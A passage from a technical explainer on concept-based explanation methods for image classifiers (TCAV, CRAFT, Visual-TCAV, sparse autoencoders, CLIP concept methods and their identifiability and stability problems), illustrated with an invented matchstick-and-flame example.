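3. Train a linear classifier to separate the flame activations from the random ones. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the flame side.
4. For each of a set of matchstick photographs, calculate the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the matchstick score changes as the activations move slightly along $v$.
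5. Count the share of photographs for which this derivative is positive. That share is the TCAV score.

If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for photograph $x$ and $X_c$ is the set of photographs of class $c$, the two quantities are

$$D_c(x) = \nabla_a S_c\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV}_c = \frac{\bigl|\{x \in X_c : D_c(x) > 0\}\bigr|}{|X_c|}$$

In an invented layer with only two detectors, suppose the gradient of the matchstick score for one photograph is 3 for the first detector and −1 for the second. If the flame vector is (0.8, 0.6), the directional derivative is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8, so this photograph counts as positive.

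Any direction gives some TCAV score, even one that separates two sets of random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random sets, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value expected from a direction with no consistent relation to the class. A concept can also pass with a score well below 0.5, which means that more of it tends to lower the class score. Someone who tests many concepts needs a stricter threshold, because a few will otherwise pass by chance.

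A concept that passes the test has a consistent effect on the score. However, its vector may stand for darkness rather than flames, since photographs of flames also tend to be dark.

### What a count of signs leaves out

If the directional derivative is positive for 80 of 100 matchstick photographs, the TCAV score is 0.80 whether the flame's effect is tiny or very large.

| Invented network | Derivative for 80 photographs | Derivative for the other 20 | Average | TCAV score |
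|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.006 | 0.80 |
| B | +3 | −0.01 | +2.398 | 0.80 |
| C | +0.01 | −5 | −0.992 | 0.80 |

In network C, more flame lowers the matchstick score on average, but the TCAV score is as high as in network B. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that "grass" and "dimples" could have identical TCAV scores for golf balls even if one contributed far more to the label.

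The choice of layer makes this worse. At the last layer of ResNet-50, each class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every photograph. The derivative therefore has the same sign for all 100 photographs, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Moving to an earlier layer avoids this, but Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn in *CRAFT* that the derivative becomes noisier the further the layer is from the output.

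The derivative also describes a hypothetical change, so the concept doesn't have to be in the photographs. If a ResNet-50 gave flame detectors a high weight for matchstick, the last-layer TCAV score for "flame" would probably be 1 even for 100 photographs of unlit matches. The score would correctly show that the network would respond to a flame, but none of those labels would have been produced by one.

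### Locating a concept and measuring its contribution

De Santis and colleagues designed Visual-TCAV to show where a concept appears in a particular photograph and how much it adds to a class score. The user still supplies example images. The program computes the concept vector by subtracting the average activations for random images from the average activations for the examples. Earlier work had found this method more consistent than training a linear classifier. The program then averages the vector over all positions to get one number $q_j$ for each feature map $j$.

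To locate the concept, the program adds up the feature maps with these numbers as weights:

$$M_u = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_j q_j A_{j,u}\Bigr)$$

Here $A_{j,u}$ is the value of feature map $j$ at cell $u$. The formula resembles Grad-CAM, but its weights come from the concept instead of the gradient of a class score. The map for "flame" is therefore the same whether the class is matchstick or candle. The program rescales the map so that 0 is the level found in random images and 1 is the level in the user's examples.

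A bright area on this map shows that the network has detected the concept there, but not that the detection affected the label. To measure the effect, Visual-TCAV applies Integrated Gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, with zeros as the baseline. It removes negative attributions and rescales the rest. The contribution of the concept is then

$$\text{Attr} = \sum_u \tilde M_u \sum_j \tilde q_j\, \mathrm{IG}_{j,u}$$

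where the tildes mark values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Activations count towards the concept only if they come from feature maps that respond to it and lie where it appears.

For example, in an invented network with two feature maps and two cells, only the first feature map responds to flames, so its weight is 1 and the second's is 0.

| Cell (invented example) | Flame map $\tilde M_u$ | Attribution, feature map 1 | Attribution, feature map 2 | Credited to "flame" |
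|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.0 × 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Wood | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

The flame contributes 0.31. The second feature map contributes 0.10 at the tip, perhaps because it responds to the match head, and this is not counted towards the flame. An ordinary heatmap would have combined the two contributions.

De Santis and colleagues used the method on a photograph of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian". The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score, which a heatmap of the animal's coat could not have shown.

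The contributions of different concepts don't necessarily add up to the whole, because concepts can overlap. "Fire" and "orange" might each receive 0.3 from largely the same activations. Because the method removes negative attributions, it also can't show a concept that lowers the class score.

De Santis and colleagues calculate a concept's contribution to a whole class by averaging over 200 photographs. If the concept appears in only some photographs of the class, they use only those. For example, they measured the contribution of "pews" to the church class on photographs of church interiors. A figure for flames measured this way would apply only to lit matches, and would be the same whether 5% or 95% of the matches in the collection were lit.

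### Letting the program propose the concepts

TCAV and Visual-TCAV test only the concepts the user chooses. Someone who collects examples of flames and sticks will not discover that the network relies on the fingers holding the match.

ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. It cuts photographs of one class into segments, enlarges each segment to the network's input size, and fills the space around it with a plain colour. It runs the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations. It then discards groups that look like outliers, such as those whose segments all come from one photograph, and computes a TCAV score for each remaining group. A person then looks at a group and names it, perhaps "flame".

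ACE shares TCAV's weakness of counting signs, and Fel and colleagues point out several others. The plain colour around a segment can affect the activations, as the grey square can in a masking test. Discarding outliers may lose information. Each segment can belong to only one group, so a segment showing the base of the flame and the top of the stick has to count as one or the other.

CRAFT, the method Fel and colleagues developed, avoids the fill by using ordinary rectangular crops, which modern networks have already seen in training. It starts from photographs that the network assigned to the class, whether or not the label was right, because the aim is to explain the network and its mistakes. The program enlarges the crops, records their activations and puts them in a table $A$ with one row for each crop. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

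$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries, concepts cannot cancel each other out, so they tend to resemble separate parts.

Suppose a layer has three detectors, and the factorisation gives the vectors (2, 1, 0) for "flame" and (0, 0, 2) for "stick". A crop with activations (4, 2, 2) is exactly two units of flame plus one unit of stick. ACE would have to put the crop in a single group.

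For ImageNet's "chain saw" class, the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four are not parts of a chainsaw. People chose the names after looking at the image crops that activated each concept most strongly.

Sometimes the crops for one concept have no obvious common feature. Fel and colleagues think this happens because a classifier gradually merges the different patterns of a class towards its final layer. To separate the patterns, they take the 10% of crops that activate the concept most and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer. This might split a confusing "burning tip" concept into the flame and the match head.

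CRAFT can also draw a heatmap for each concept, showing which pixels activated it, whereas an ordinary heatmap shows which pixels affected the class score. Grad-CAM and similar methods use the rate at which the concept's value changes with the activations. That value comes from an optimisation and has no simple formula, so Fel and colleagues calculate the rate from the conditions that the solution has to satisfy, a technique called implicit differentiation.

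Fel and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet50 labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow. They suggest that the network mistook the astronaut's trousers for ski pants, because its training data probably included no spacesuits. This is a much better lead than a heatmap with a bright patch on the legs. To confirm it, someone would still have to edit the trousers or the ground and check whether the network still labels the photograph "shovel".

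### Turning activations into percentages

A concept that people can recognise may have little effect on the label, so CRAFT measures importance separately. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs them through the rest of the network and records how much the output $Y$ varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of this variance that would remain, on average, if the multipliers for all the other concepts were fixed:

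$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the multiplier for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ denotes all the other multipliers. Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with TCAV's by removing or adding the most important concepts and recording the change in the class score. On more than 100,000 images, the score changed faster when they followed the Sobol ranking. They altered activations instead of pixels, so they did not have to choose a fill.

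If the concepts come from the last layer, importance can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, and the activations are approximately a sum of concepts. Combining the two gives

$$S_c \approx b_c + \sum_k u_k\,(w_c \cdot W_k)$$

where $u_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the photograph, $W_k$ is its vector, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. Suppose the three invented detectors have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for matchstick. One unit of flame then adds 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the score, and one unit of stick adds 1 × 2 = 2.

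| Concept (invented example) | Amount | Score per unit | Contribution | Share of the sum | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 60% | 69% |
| Stick | 1 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 31% |

The last two columns describe the same crop and network, but they differ because variance grows with the square of a contribution. The Sobol index therefore compares 9 with 4, while the simple share compares 3 with 2. To interpret an importance of 69% for the flame, a reader needs to know which calculation produced it.

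An advantage of the Sobol index is that it can reveal when concepts interact. If the score were the product of the two multipliers, so that the network needed both flame and stick, each concept would have an index of 57%, and the total of 114% would show that they interact. However, a network that accepts either part, with a score of $1-(1-M_1)(1-M_2)$, gives the same indices, so the Sobol index can't tell these two networks apart any better than Integrated Gradients or LIME can.

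### A catalogue of concepts for every ImageNet class

LENS is a public website that applies these methods to one ResNet50 and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Thomas Serre's laboratory at Brown University launched it in 2023. According to Serre Lab's *LENS Project*, each class has a page with its ten most important concepts. The page shows each concept as an artificial image generated to activate it strongly, and clicking on the image brings up crops of real photographs that activate the same concept.

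CRAFT, applied to the last layer, finds the concepts. Serre Lab's *LENS Method* defines a concept's importance as its average contribution to the class score, over all the photographs that the network assigned to the class. If a concept has an importance of 30%, it supplied 30% of the sum of those scores. This corresponds to the 60% and 40% in the invented example, averaged over a class.

The average can hide large differences between photographs. A flame that adds 6 points in half the photographs and nothing in the rest has the same average as one that adds 3 points in all of them. The site partly makes up for this with a chart that shows each photograph as a dot, coloured by its most important concept. If the model relied on different concepts for lit and unlit matches, the two groups could appear in different colours.

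A percentage is also harder to interpret when a concept counts against the class. If a dark background lowered the invented score from 5 to 4, the flame's 3 points would be 75% of the total, the stick's 2 points would be 50%, and the background's −1 point would be −25%.

For espresso, the concepts include black coffee, foam, latte art patterns and a handle, which Serre Lab calls a bias. According to the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *LENS*, the network also identifies many of the bee images by the flowers rather than the insect.

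The percentages from LENS aren't enough to support the claim about bees, because they don't show whether the flowers are necessary or sufficient for the label. Flowers might supply 40% of the bee score in a network that would still label the insect correctly without them, as long as no other class scored nearly as high. LENS is still a good way to find cues that nobody thought to test.

### Rebuilding a prediction from pieces of other photographs

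Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, test whether a list of concepts is enough to produce the label. They start from up to 60 photographs that the network assigned to a class. They then use an attribution method at a hidden layer to remove activations that don't support the class and give more weight to those that support it strongly. Finally, they use non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the remaining activations to six concept vectors.

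For each vector, the program searches the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for the crop whose activations are closest to it in direction. It stacks the six crops into one image and runs the network on it. If the concepts support the class, the network should give this image the original label.

The test might have succeeded only because the crops came from photographs of the class. Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore repeated it using only photographs that the network had given some other label. For basketball, the six crops came from photographs labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball, and the network labelled the combined image "basketball". The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 classes for which the test succeeded.

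| Network | Last layer, any photographs | Last layer, other labels only | Earlier layer, any photographs | Earlier layer, other labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.1% | 71.0% | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet34 | 92.5% | 65.4% | 34.3% | 20.0% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 72.8% | 42.9% | 22.0% | 14.0% |

The last layer did better in every case, but its crops were 74 pixels wide compared with 32 for the earlier layer. Larger crops contain more of an object, which could explain part of the difference.

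The 71% figure comes from the first version of the paper. A June 2025 revision reports 91.1% for the same kind of test on a ResNet50, using four crops instead of six and taking them from the training photographs. The newer figure replaces the older one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the test changed. ImageNet has far more training photographs than validation photographs, and the wider choice of crops may account for some of the increase.

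Even a result of 91.1% shows only that the concepts together are sufficient. Some of them may be unnecessary, and the test doesn't measure how much each one counts. The exclusion is also based on the network's labels, not the contents of the photographs, so a photograph labelled "volleyball" could contain a basketball that the network missed.

Herdt and Otero Baguer found that explaining one class at a time can produce nearly identical explanations for similar classes, as happened with their crops for Alaskan malamute and Siberian husky. When they stacked the malamute crops, the probability of malamute was only 0.14, behind Eskimo dog at 0.37. They therefore trained a linear classifier to separate activations that support malamute from those that support husky, and used it instead of the attribution method to choose and weight the activations. With the new crops, the probability of malamute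 rose to 0.50.

The same approach would suit the matchstick. A list of six concepts for the matchstick class alone might well include a flame, but if the class were compared with candle, the flame might disappear from the list and leave the wood.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT produces a short list of concepts for one class, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features that all the classes share. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and then rebuild the activations from that list. Researchers want so many features mainly because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has detectors by using overlapping combinations of detectors. If so, a single detector would respond to several unrelated patterns, and looking at detectors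 one by one would be misleading.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the technique to a ConvNeXt that sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, so each photograph supplies 49 lists of 768 activations. The autoencoder turns each list $a$ into 8,192 feature values $z$, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

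$$z = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the average size of the features:

$$\text{MSE}(\hat a, a) + 0.01 \cdot \text{mean}(|z|)$$

The penalty pushes most features to zero for any given cell, so each feature has to stand for something fairly specific. The rebuilt activations captured 99.8% of the variance in the originals on test photographs. That is a good result for the autoencoder, but it doesn't show that the features mean anything to people.

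To interpret a feature, Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated it most. Several features matched recognisable parts, such as landing gear, the cockpit area or the struts between a biplane's wings, but few did so exactly. One feature responded only on the Boeing 737, mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines. Naming it "landing gear" would be misleading, since it may be closer to a detector for one type of aircraft.

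In another pair, one feature responded to windows along the fuselage on business jets and the other to those on airliners. An autoencoder applied to an ImageNet classifier might similarly have one feature for flames on matches and another for flames on candles. Anyone asking whether the network uses "the flame" would then need to specify which feature they meant.

Sharma also tested eight features by setting each one to zero, rebuilding the activations and running the remaining layers. Rebuilding introduces small errors, so Sharma compared the results with those from activations the autoencoder had rebuilt with nothing removed, and with a random feature removed. In a separate test, Sharma blurred the part of the photograph that matched the feature. Sharma concludes that the evidence for a label is often spread over several regions and features. Removing a single flame feature could therefore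 make little difference even in a network that relies heavily on flames.

Sharma chose the eight features from the 100 with the strongest activations, partly because people could interpret them. They are therefore not a typical sample, and we can infer little from them about the other 8,092 features.

### Explaining CLIP through words

CLIP needs a different approach because it doesn't have a fixed weight for each class. It turns a photograph into one list of numbers and each class name into another, then chooses the name whose list is most similar to the photograph's. It also turns phrases such as "made of wood" into comparable lists, so a phrase can serve as a concept vector without any example images.

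Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, describe a method of this kind, EZPC. It converts the photograph and the class name into amounts of several thousand concepts. If $c_{x,j}$ is the amount of concept $j$ for photograph $x$, and $c_{k,j}$ is the amount for class name $k$, the class score is

$$\text{score}(x,k) = \sum_j c_{x,j}\, c_{k,j}$$

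Each product is the contribution of one concept. In an invented example, a photograph of a burning match has values of 0.8 for "flame" and 0.3 for "wooden", and the word "matchstick" has values of 0.5 and 0.9 for the same concepts. "Flame" then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and "wooden" contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A concept contributes much only if its value is high for both the photograph and the word, so a dark background would contribute little if the word "matchstick" had no association with darkness.

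A language model wrote concept phrases for each class, and the conversion starts from CLIP's own lists for those phrases. Training then adjusts the conversion to stay close to the phrases and to reproduce CLIP's original probabilities. Ozdemir and colleagues found that these two goals conflict. When they gave more weight to reproducing CLIP's probabilities, accuracy improved, but the explanations began to include concepts unrelated to the photograph.

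The EZPC paper describes the explanations as faithful by construction, because the contributions add up exactly to the score. They are faithful to EZPC's own classifier, which doesn't quite match CLIP. On a test with 100 ImageNet classes, EZPC scored 68.2% against CLIP's 69.3%, but with all 1,000 classes it scored 48.1% against 53.0%. Each figure is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on classes used in training and on classes held back. So for some photographs, EZPC explains a label that CLIP would not have given.

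Earlier methods lost more accuracy. SpLiCE, which describes each photograph as a short weighted list of concepts, was 30.0% accurate on the same 1,000 classes and needs a separate optimisation for every photograph. Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues left CLIP's predictions unchanged. They divided the output of its image encoder among image patches, layers and attention heads, and used text to interpret what each component contributes.

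### Named concepts on a heatmap

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines automatically found concepts, names and heatmaps in one method for ordinary classifiers. A language model first suggests visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches photographs of the class for each attribute. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the photographs and passes a test of how well the outlined regions cover the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

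ConEx computes the concept vector by averaging the activations for 100 outlined segments that show the concept and subtracting the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. To keep a segment's shape from affecting its activations, ConEx carries the outline through the network and discards activations outside it at every layer. It then locates the concept much as Visual-TCAV does and multiplies the result by a relevance map from layer-wise relevance propagation. An area of the resulting map is bright only if the network detects the concept there and the detection supports the class.

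The weight of each concept in the final heatmap comes from a masking test. If $p$ is the probability of the class and $p_{\setminus k}$ is its probability after the program has set the region of concept $k$ to zero, the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{p - p_{\setminus k}}{p}$$

If hiding the flame lowered the probability of matchstick from 0.84 to 0.21 (invented figures), the flame would have a weight of 0.75. This step has two problems that masking also has. It requires a choice of what to fill the hidden area with, and it uses probabilities instead of class scores.

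On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, ConEx had an insertion area of 59.1 and a deletion area of 8.5, compared with 58.0 and 9.5 for the next-best method. The lead is small, and ConEx may benefit because it already uses masking to set its weights. It also scored highest on artificial pictures of birds, where the experimenters could remove a beak or a wing and measure the true effect. In a study, 58 participants picked the right description of a highlighted concept from five options 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE.

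The heatmaps work only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, ConEx can build concept vectors and assess how they relate to a class, but it can't show where in a photograph a concept contributed to the label.

The list of concepts is a more serious limitation, because it may leave out cues the network uses. A faithful explanation has to include any spurious cue the network relies on, even though Elisha and colleagues suggest that using concepts people recognise may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on the explanation. A language model asked to describe a bee may not mention flowers, and a filter based on coverage of the object favours concepts that lie on the bee. For the matchstick class, "wooden stick" would almost certainly pass the filter. "Flame" might pass or fail depending on whether the outline of the match includes the fire, and the program would probably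 never measure the effect of "dark background".

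## Checking that a concept means what its label says

A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of a traffic light at night "jack-o'-lantern". To find out why, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, treated the detectors in the network's last layer as concepts and described each one in words. The concept that added most to the jack-o'-lantern score was described as "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires", but closer inspection showed that the detector responded to very dark images. Most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns in the training data have dark backgrounds, so the network had apparently learned darkness as a cue for the class.

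The detector's activation was 1.92, and its weight was 0.24 for jack-o'-lantern and 0.15 for traffic light. It therefore added 0.46 to the score for jack-o'-lantern, the wrong class, and 0.29 to the score for traffic light, the right one. The three strongest concepts listed for each class add up to 0.86 for jack-o'-lantern and 0.80 for traffic light. Without this detector, the sums would be 0.40 and 0.52, so traffic light would lead. These sums are only a rough guide because the lists leave out most of the layer. Brightening the photograph and running the network again would be a stronger test.

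The mistake was noticeable because the photograph showed a traffic light, which has no flame. If it had shown a burning match, the description would have seemed obviously right, and the explanation would have attributed the effect of the darkness to the flame.

### Several sets of concepts can fit the same activations

Programs that look for concepts by themselves, such as CRAFT and sparse autoencoders, choose vectors that rebuild the network's activations well. Often more than one set of vectors does this equally well. Suppose a layer has two detectors, and the true concepts are flame, with the vector (1, 0), and darkness, with the vector (0, 1). A photograph with activations (3, 1) then contains three units of flame and one of darkness. The same activations are also two units of (1, 1) plus one unit of (1, −1), which someone might name "flame in the dark" and "flame in daylight". Both pairs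 of vectors perfectly rebuild the activations for every possible photograph, so the rebuilding error can't show which pair is right.

CRAFT's rule against negative numbers excludes (1, −1) but can leave other alternatives. If no photograph in the collection contained more darkness than flame, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) would also fit without negative amounts.

Leemann and colleagues call a method identifiable if it is guaranteed to find the true concepts. They assume that a known number of components $z$ produced each image, and that the network's activations are $e = Dz$, where the matrix $D$ mixes the components in a way that can be undone. The method returns a matrix $M$ of concept vectors and succeeds if, for every image,

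$$Me = PSz$$

where $S$ rescales the components and $P$ changes their order. Each concept must therefore correspond to exactly one component. The researchers prove that this holds under any of four sets of conditions. The first two belong to standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), and the others to methods they developed themselves.

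| Method | Condition on the components | Condition on the images or the network |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | uncorrelated, with different variances | the network encodes them at right angles |
| ICA | statistically independent, and at most one follows a bell curve | none beyond $e = Dz$ |
| Disjoint mechanisms | none | small changes in different components alter different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | none | small changes alter the image in perpendicular directions, and their relative sizes vary between images |

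The last two also require the network to ignore any change in the image that doesn't come from the components.

Photographs of matches are unlikely to meet these conditions. Flames and darkness tend to appear together, which rules out PCA and ICA. A flame's colour occupies the same pixels as its shape, so the disjoint method is not guaranteed to separate "fire" from "orange".

In tests on artificial pictures of bars, each of the two new methods recovered the components perfectly where its conditions held, and failed where they didn't. Leemann and colleagues also trained a small classifier on computer-generated scenes with six known components, such as the colour of the floor and the shape of an object. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how closely its concepts matched single components. With no correlation between components, ICA scored 0.65 and the disjoint method 0.37. When the floor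 and background colours were correlated, ICA fell to 0.31 and the disjoint method scored 0.39. The disjoint method therefore did better under correlation, but 0.39 is still a poor match in scenes far simpler than a photograph. They acknowledge that real images rarely meet the methods' conditions strictly.

### How the example photographs shape a concept

Choosing the concepts by hand doesn't remove the problem, because the concept vector then depends on the example photographs. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much this matters. They took a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it with two probe datasets (photographs with concept labels), ADE20k with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103. For each scene, they fitted a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to the network's predictions and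 listed the concepts with the largest weights.

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Conference room | swivel chair, table, microphone, chair, document | bench, napkin, plate, candle, table |

An explanation can use only the concepts labelled in the collection, which probably accounts for some of these differences. But the results also differed for concepts labelled in both collections. The researchers computed a TCAV vector from each collection for 32 such concepts and measured the cosine between each concept's two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was only about 0.08, although each vector was fairly good at recognising its concept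 in its own collection. They also used a method that names individual detectors, and 60 of 123 detectors got very different names from the two collections, such as detector 239, which was named "pool table" using one and "horse" using the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but later work makes clear that such a dataset can repeat the training data's correlations. If flames usually appear in the dark in the training photographs, they will in the probe dataset too, and the vector for "flame" may again pick up the darkness.

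*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such correlations on a network that detects skin cancer. The outline of a microscope lens was added to some of the test images of melanoma. The network had never seen this outline in training, so it couldn't have learned to rely on it. Even so, as the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear classifier trained to detect the lens from the network's activations gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance. Two kinds of concept vector also gave the lens substantial importance, but the amount varied erratically.

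Their alternative, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts and the class labels, and reports how much is left unexplained. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the lens in the last two layers of this network. In networks trained with the lens as a shortcut, the lens's share rose to as much as 43% at the output.

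When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns their shared variation to whichever contributes more. This is a reasonable convention, but it can't separate flame from darkness if every flame in the collection is in the dark, because the activations then contain nothing to distinguish them. The user needs a probe dataset that also includes flames in daylight, even if the training data had few.

### Concepts that are hard to learn, and lists that are too long

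Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network can recognise a toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to recognise each concept from the activations of an ImageNet network. They compared these classifiers with a network that classifies scenes, using a precision score adjusted for how common each concept or scene is. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. On bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for species.

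The top five concepts for "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to learn than the bathroom class. The researchers conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the scene network had been trained specifically to recognise scenes. A network could also rely on a crude version of "toilet", such as a white curved surface, without recognising toilets reliably. "Toilet" would then be the wrong name for what the network uses. For the matchstick class, "flame" is probably easy to learn, but "unburnt match head" may be much harder because the head covers only a few pixels.

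Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to check, and some methods choose from more than a thousand. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts from a list appeared in a photograph and then predict which of four classes the network had chosen.

| Concepts in the list | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
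| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend no more than 32. Shortening a list makes it easier to read but doesn't make the network use fewer concepts. EZPC, the method for explaining CLIP, has 4,751 concepts for ImageNet and displays the top ten. In a test with 100 classes, Ozdemir and colleagues counted an average of 490 active concepts per photograph.

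### Concept vectors that overlap

Concepts that often appear together tend to get similar vectors. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) shows this with photographs of celebrities, where neckties, beards and moustaches mostly appear on men. Adding the "necktie" vector to the activations of an image generator gave the faces a necktie, but also a moustache and glasses. In photographs of matches, "flame" would probably overlap with "orange", and "stick" with the hand that holds it.

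Their remedy trains all the vectors together and penalises any that are not at right angles. If the rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, each scaled to length 1, the program minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top} - I\rVert_F^2$$

The first term keeps each vector pointing towards its own concept. The second is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other. If $\alpha$ is too large, the second term dominates and the vectors no longer represent any concept. With a suitable value, the vectors were almost exactly at right angles and on average still detected their concepts nearly as well as before, although some, such as "young", got worse.

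To test the remedy, Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair and planted a shortcut by adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond photographs and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the two artefacts would overlap. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations slightly reduced the network's dependence on the timestamp but sharply lowered its accuracy on clean photographs. Removing the adjusted vector worked well on both clean and timestamped photographs.

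Putting concept vectors at right angles makes sense for unrelated concepts, such as a timestamp and a box. It is harder to justify for flame and orange, because most flames are orange. In the invented layer from the TCAV example, the gradient is (3, −1), and moving along the flame vector (0.8, 0.6) raised the matchstick score at a rate of 1.8. An orange vector of (0.6, 0.8) gives a rate of 1.0. Turning it until it is at right angles to the flame vector makes it (−0.6, 0.8), and the rate becomes −2.6. Both rates for orange are correct, but they measure different effects. The first is the effect of more orange together with the flame that usually comes with it, and the second is the effect of more orange with the amount of flame held constant. A report that orange "counts against" matchstick would be misleading unless it explained that flame was held constant.

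### Features that change between training runs

Sparse autoencoders start from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders several times on the same activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They paired each feature with its closest match in another run, and the average cosine similarity was only about 0.5. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in the next. They interpret the average to mean that roughly half of the concepts survive a new run, but it could also mean that most features have a mediocre match.

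They proposed to stabilise the features by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real activations, and reported much better agreement between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the improvement came from the experiment's design. All the runs with the new method began from the same feature directions, so they agreed perfectly before training started. When Brzozowski and Chung tested the method on activations from a language model and gave each run its own random start, the runs ended an average of about 0.35 apart, against 0.17 for an ordinary autoencoder. This is strong evidence against the claim about stability, though the method may have other advantages. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung propose a different remedy, which improved agreement between runs on another language model.

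Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation for the instability. They trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared in the others about 75% of the time on average. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, though, these unstable features covered much the same range of directions in every run. The autoencoders had divided the same region of the activations into different features, which is the identifiability problem again.

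If image classifiers behave similarly, "something to do with flames" could be reproducible while the split into "flame on a match" and "flame on a candle" is an accident of one run. Training a second autoencoder would help to test this. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing how removing each of two matched features changes the output, as well as measuring the angle between them. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so features from later layers may be safer to name.

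### Photographs that separate fire from its companions

The most useful check on a "flame" concept is to run the network on photographs where fire, colour, brightness and darkness don't occur together. The table shows which photographs should strongly activate the concept under each of five interpretations.

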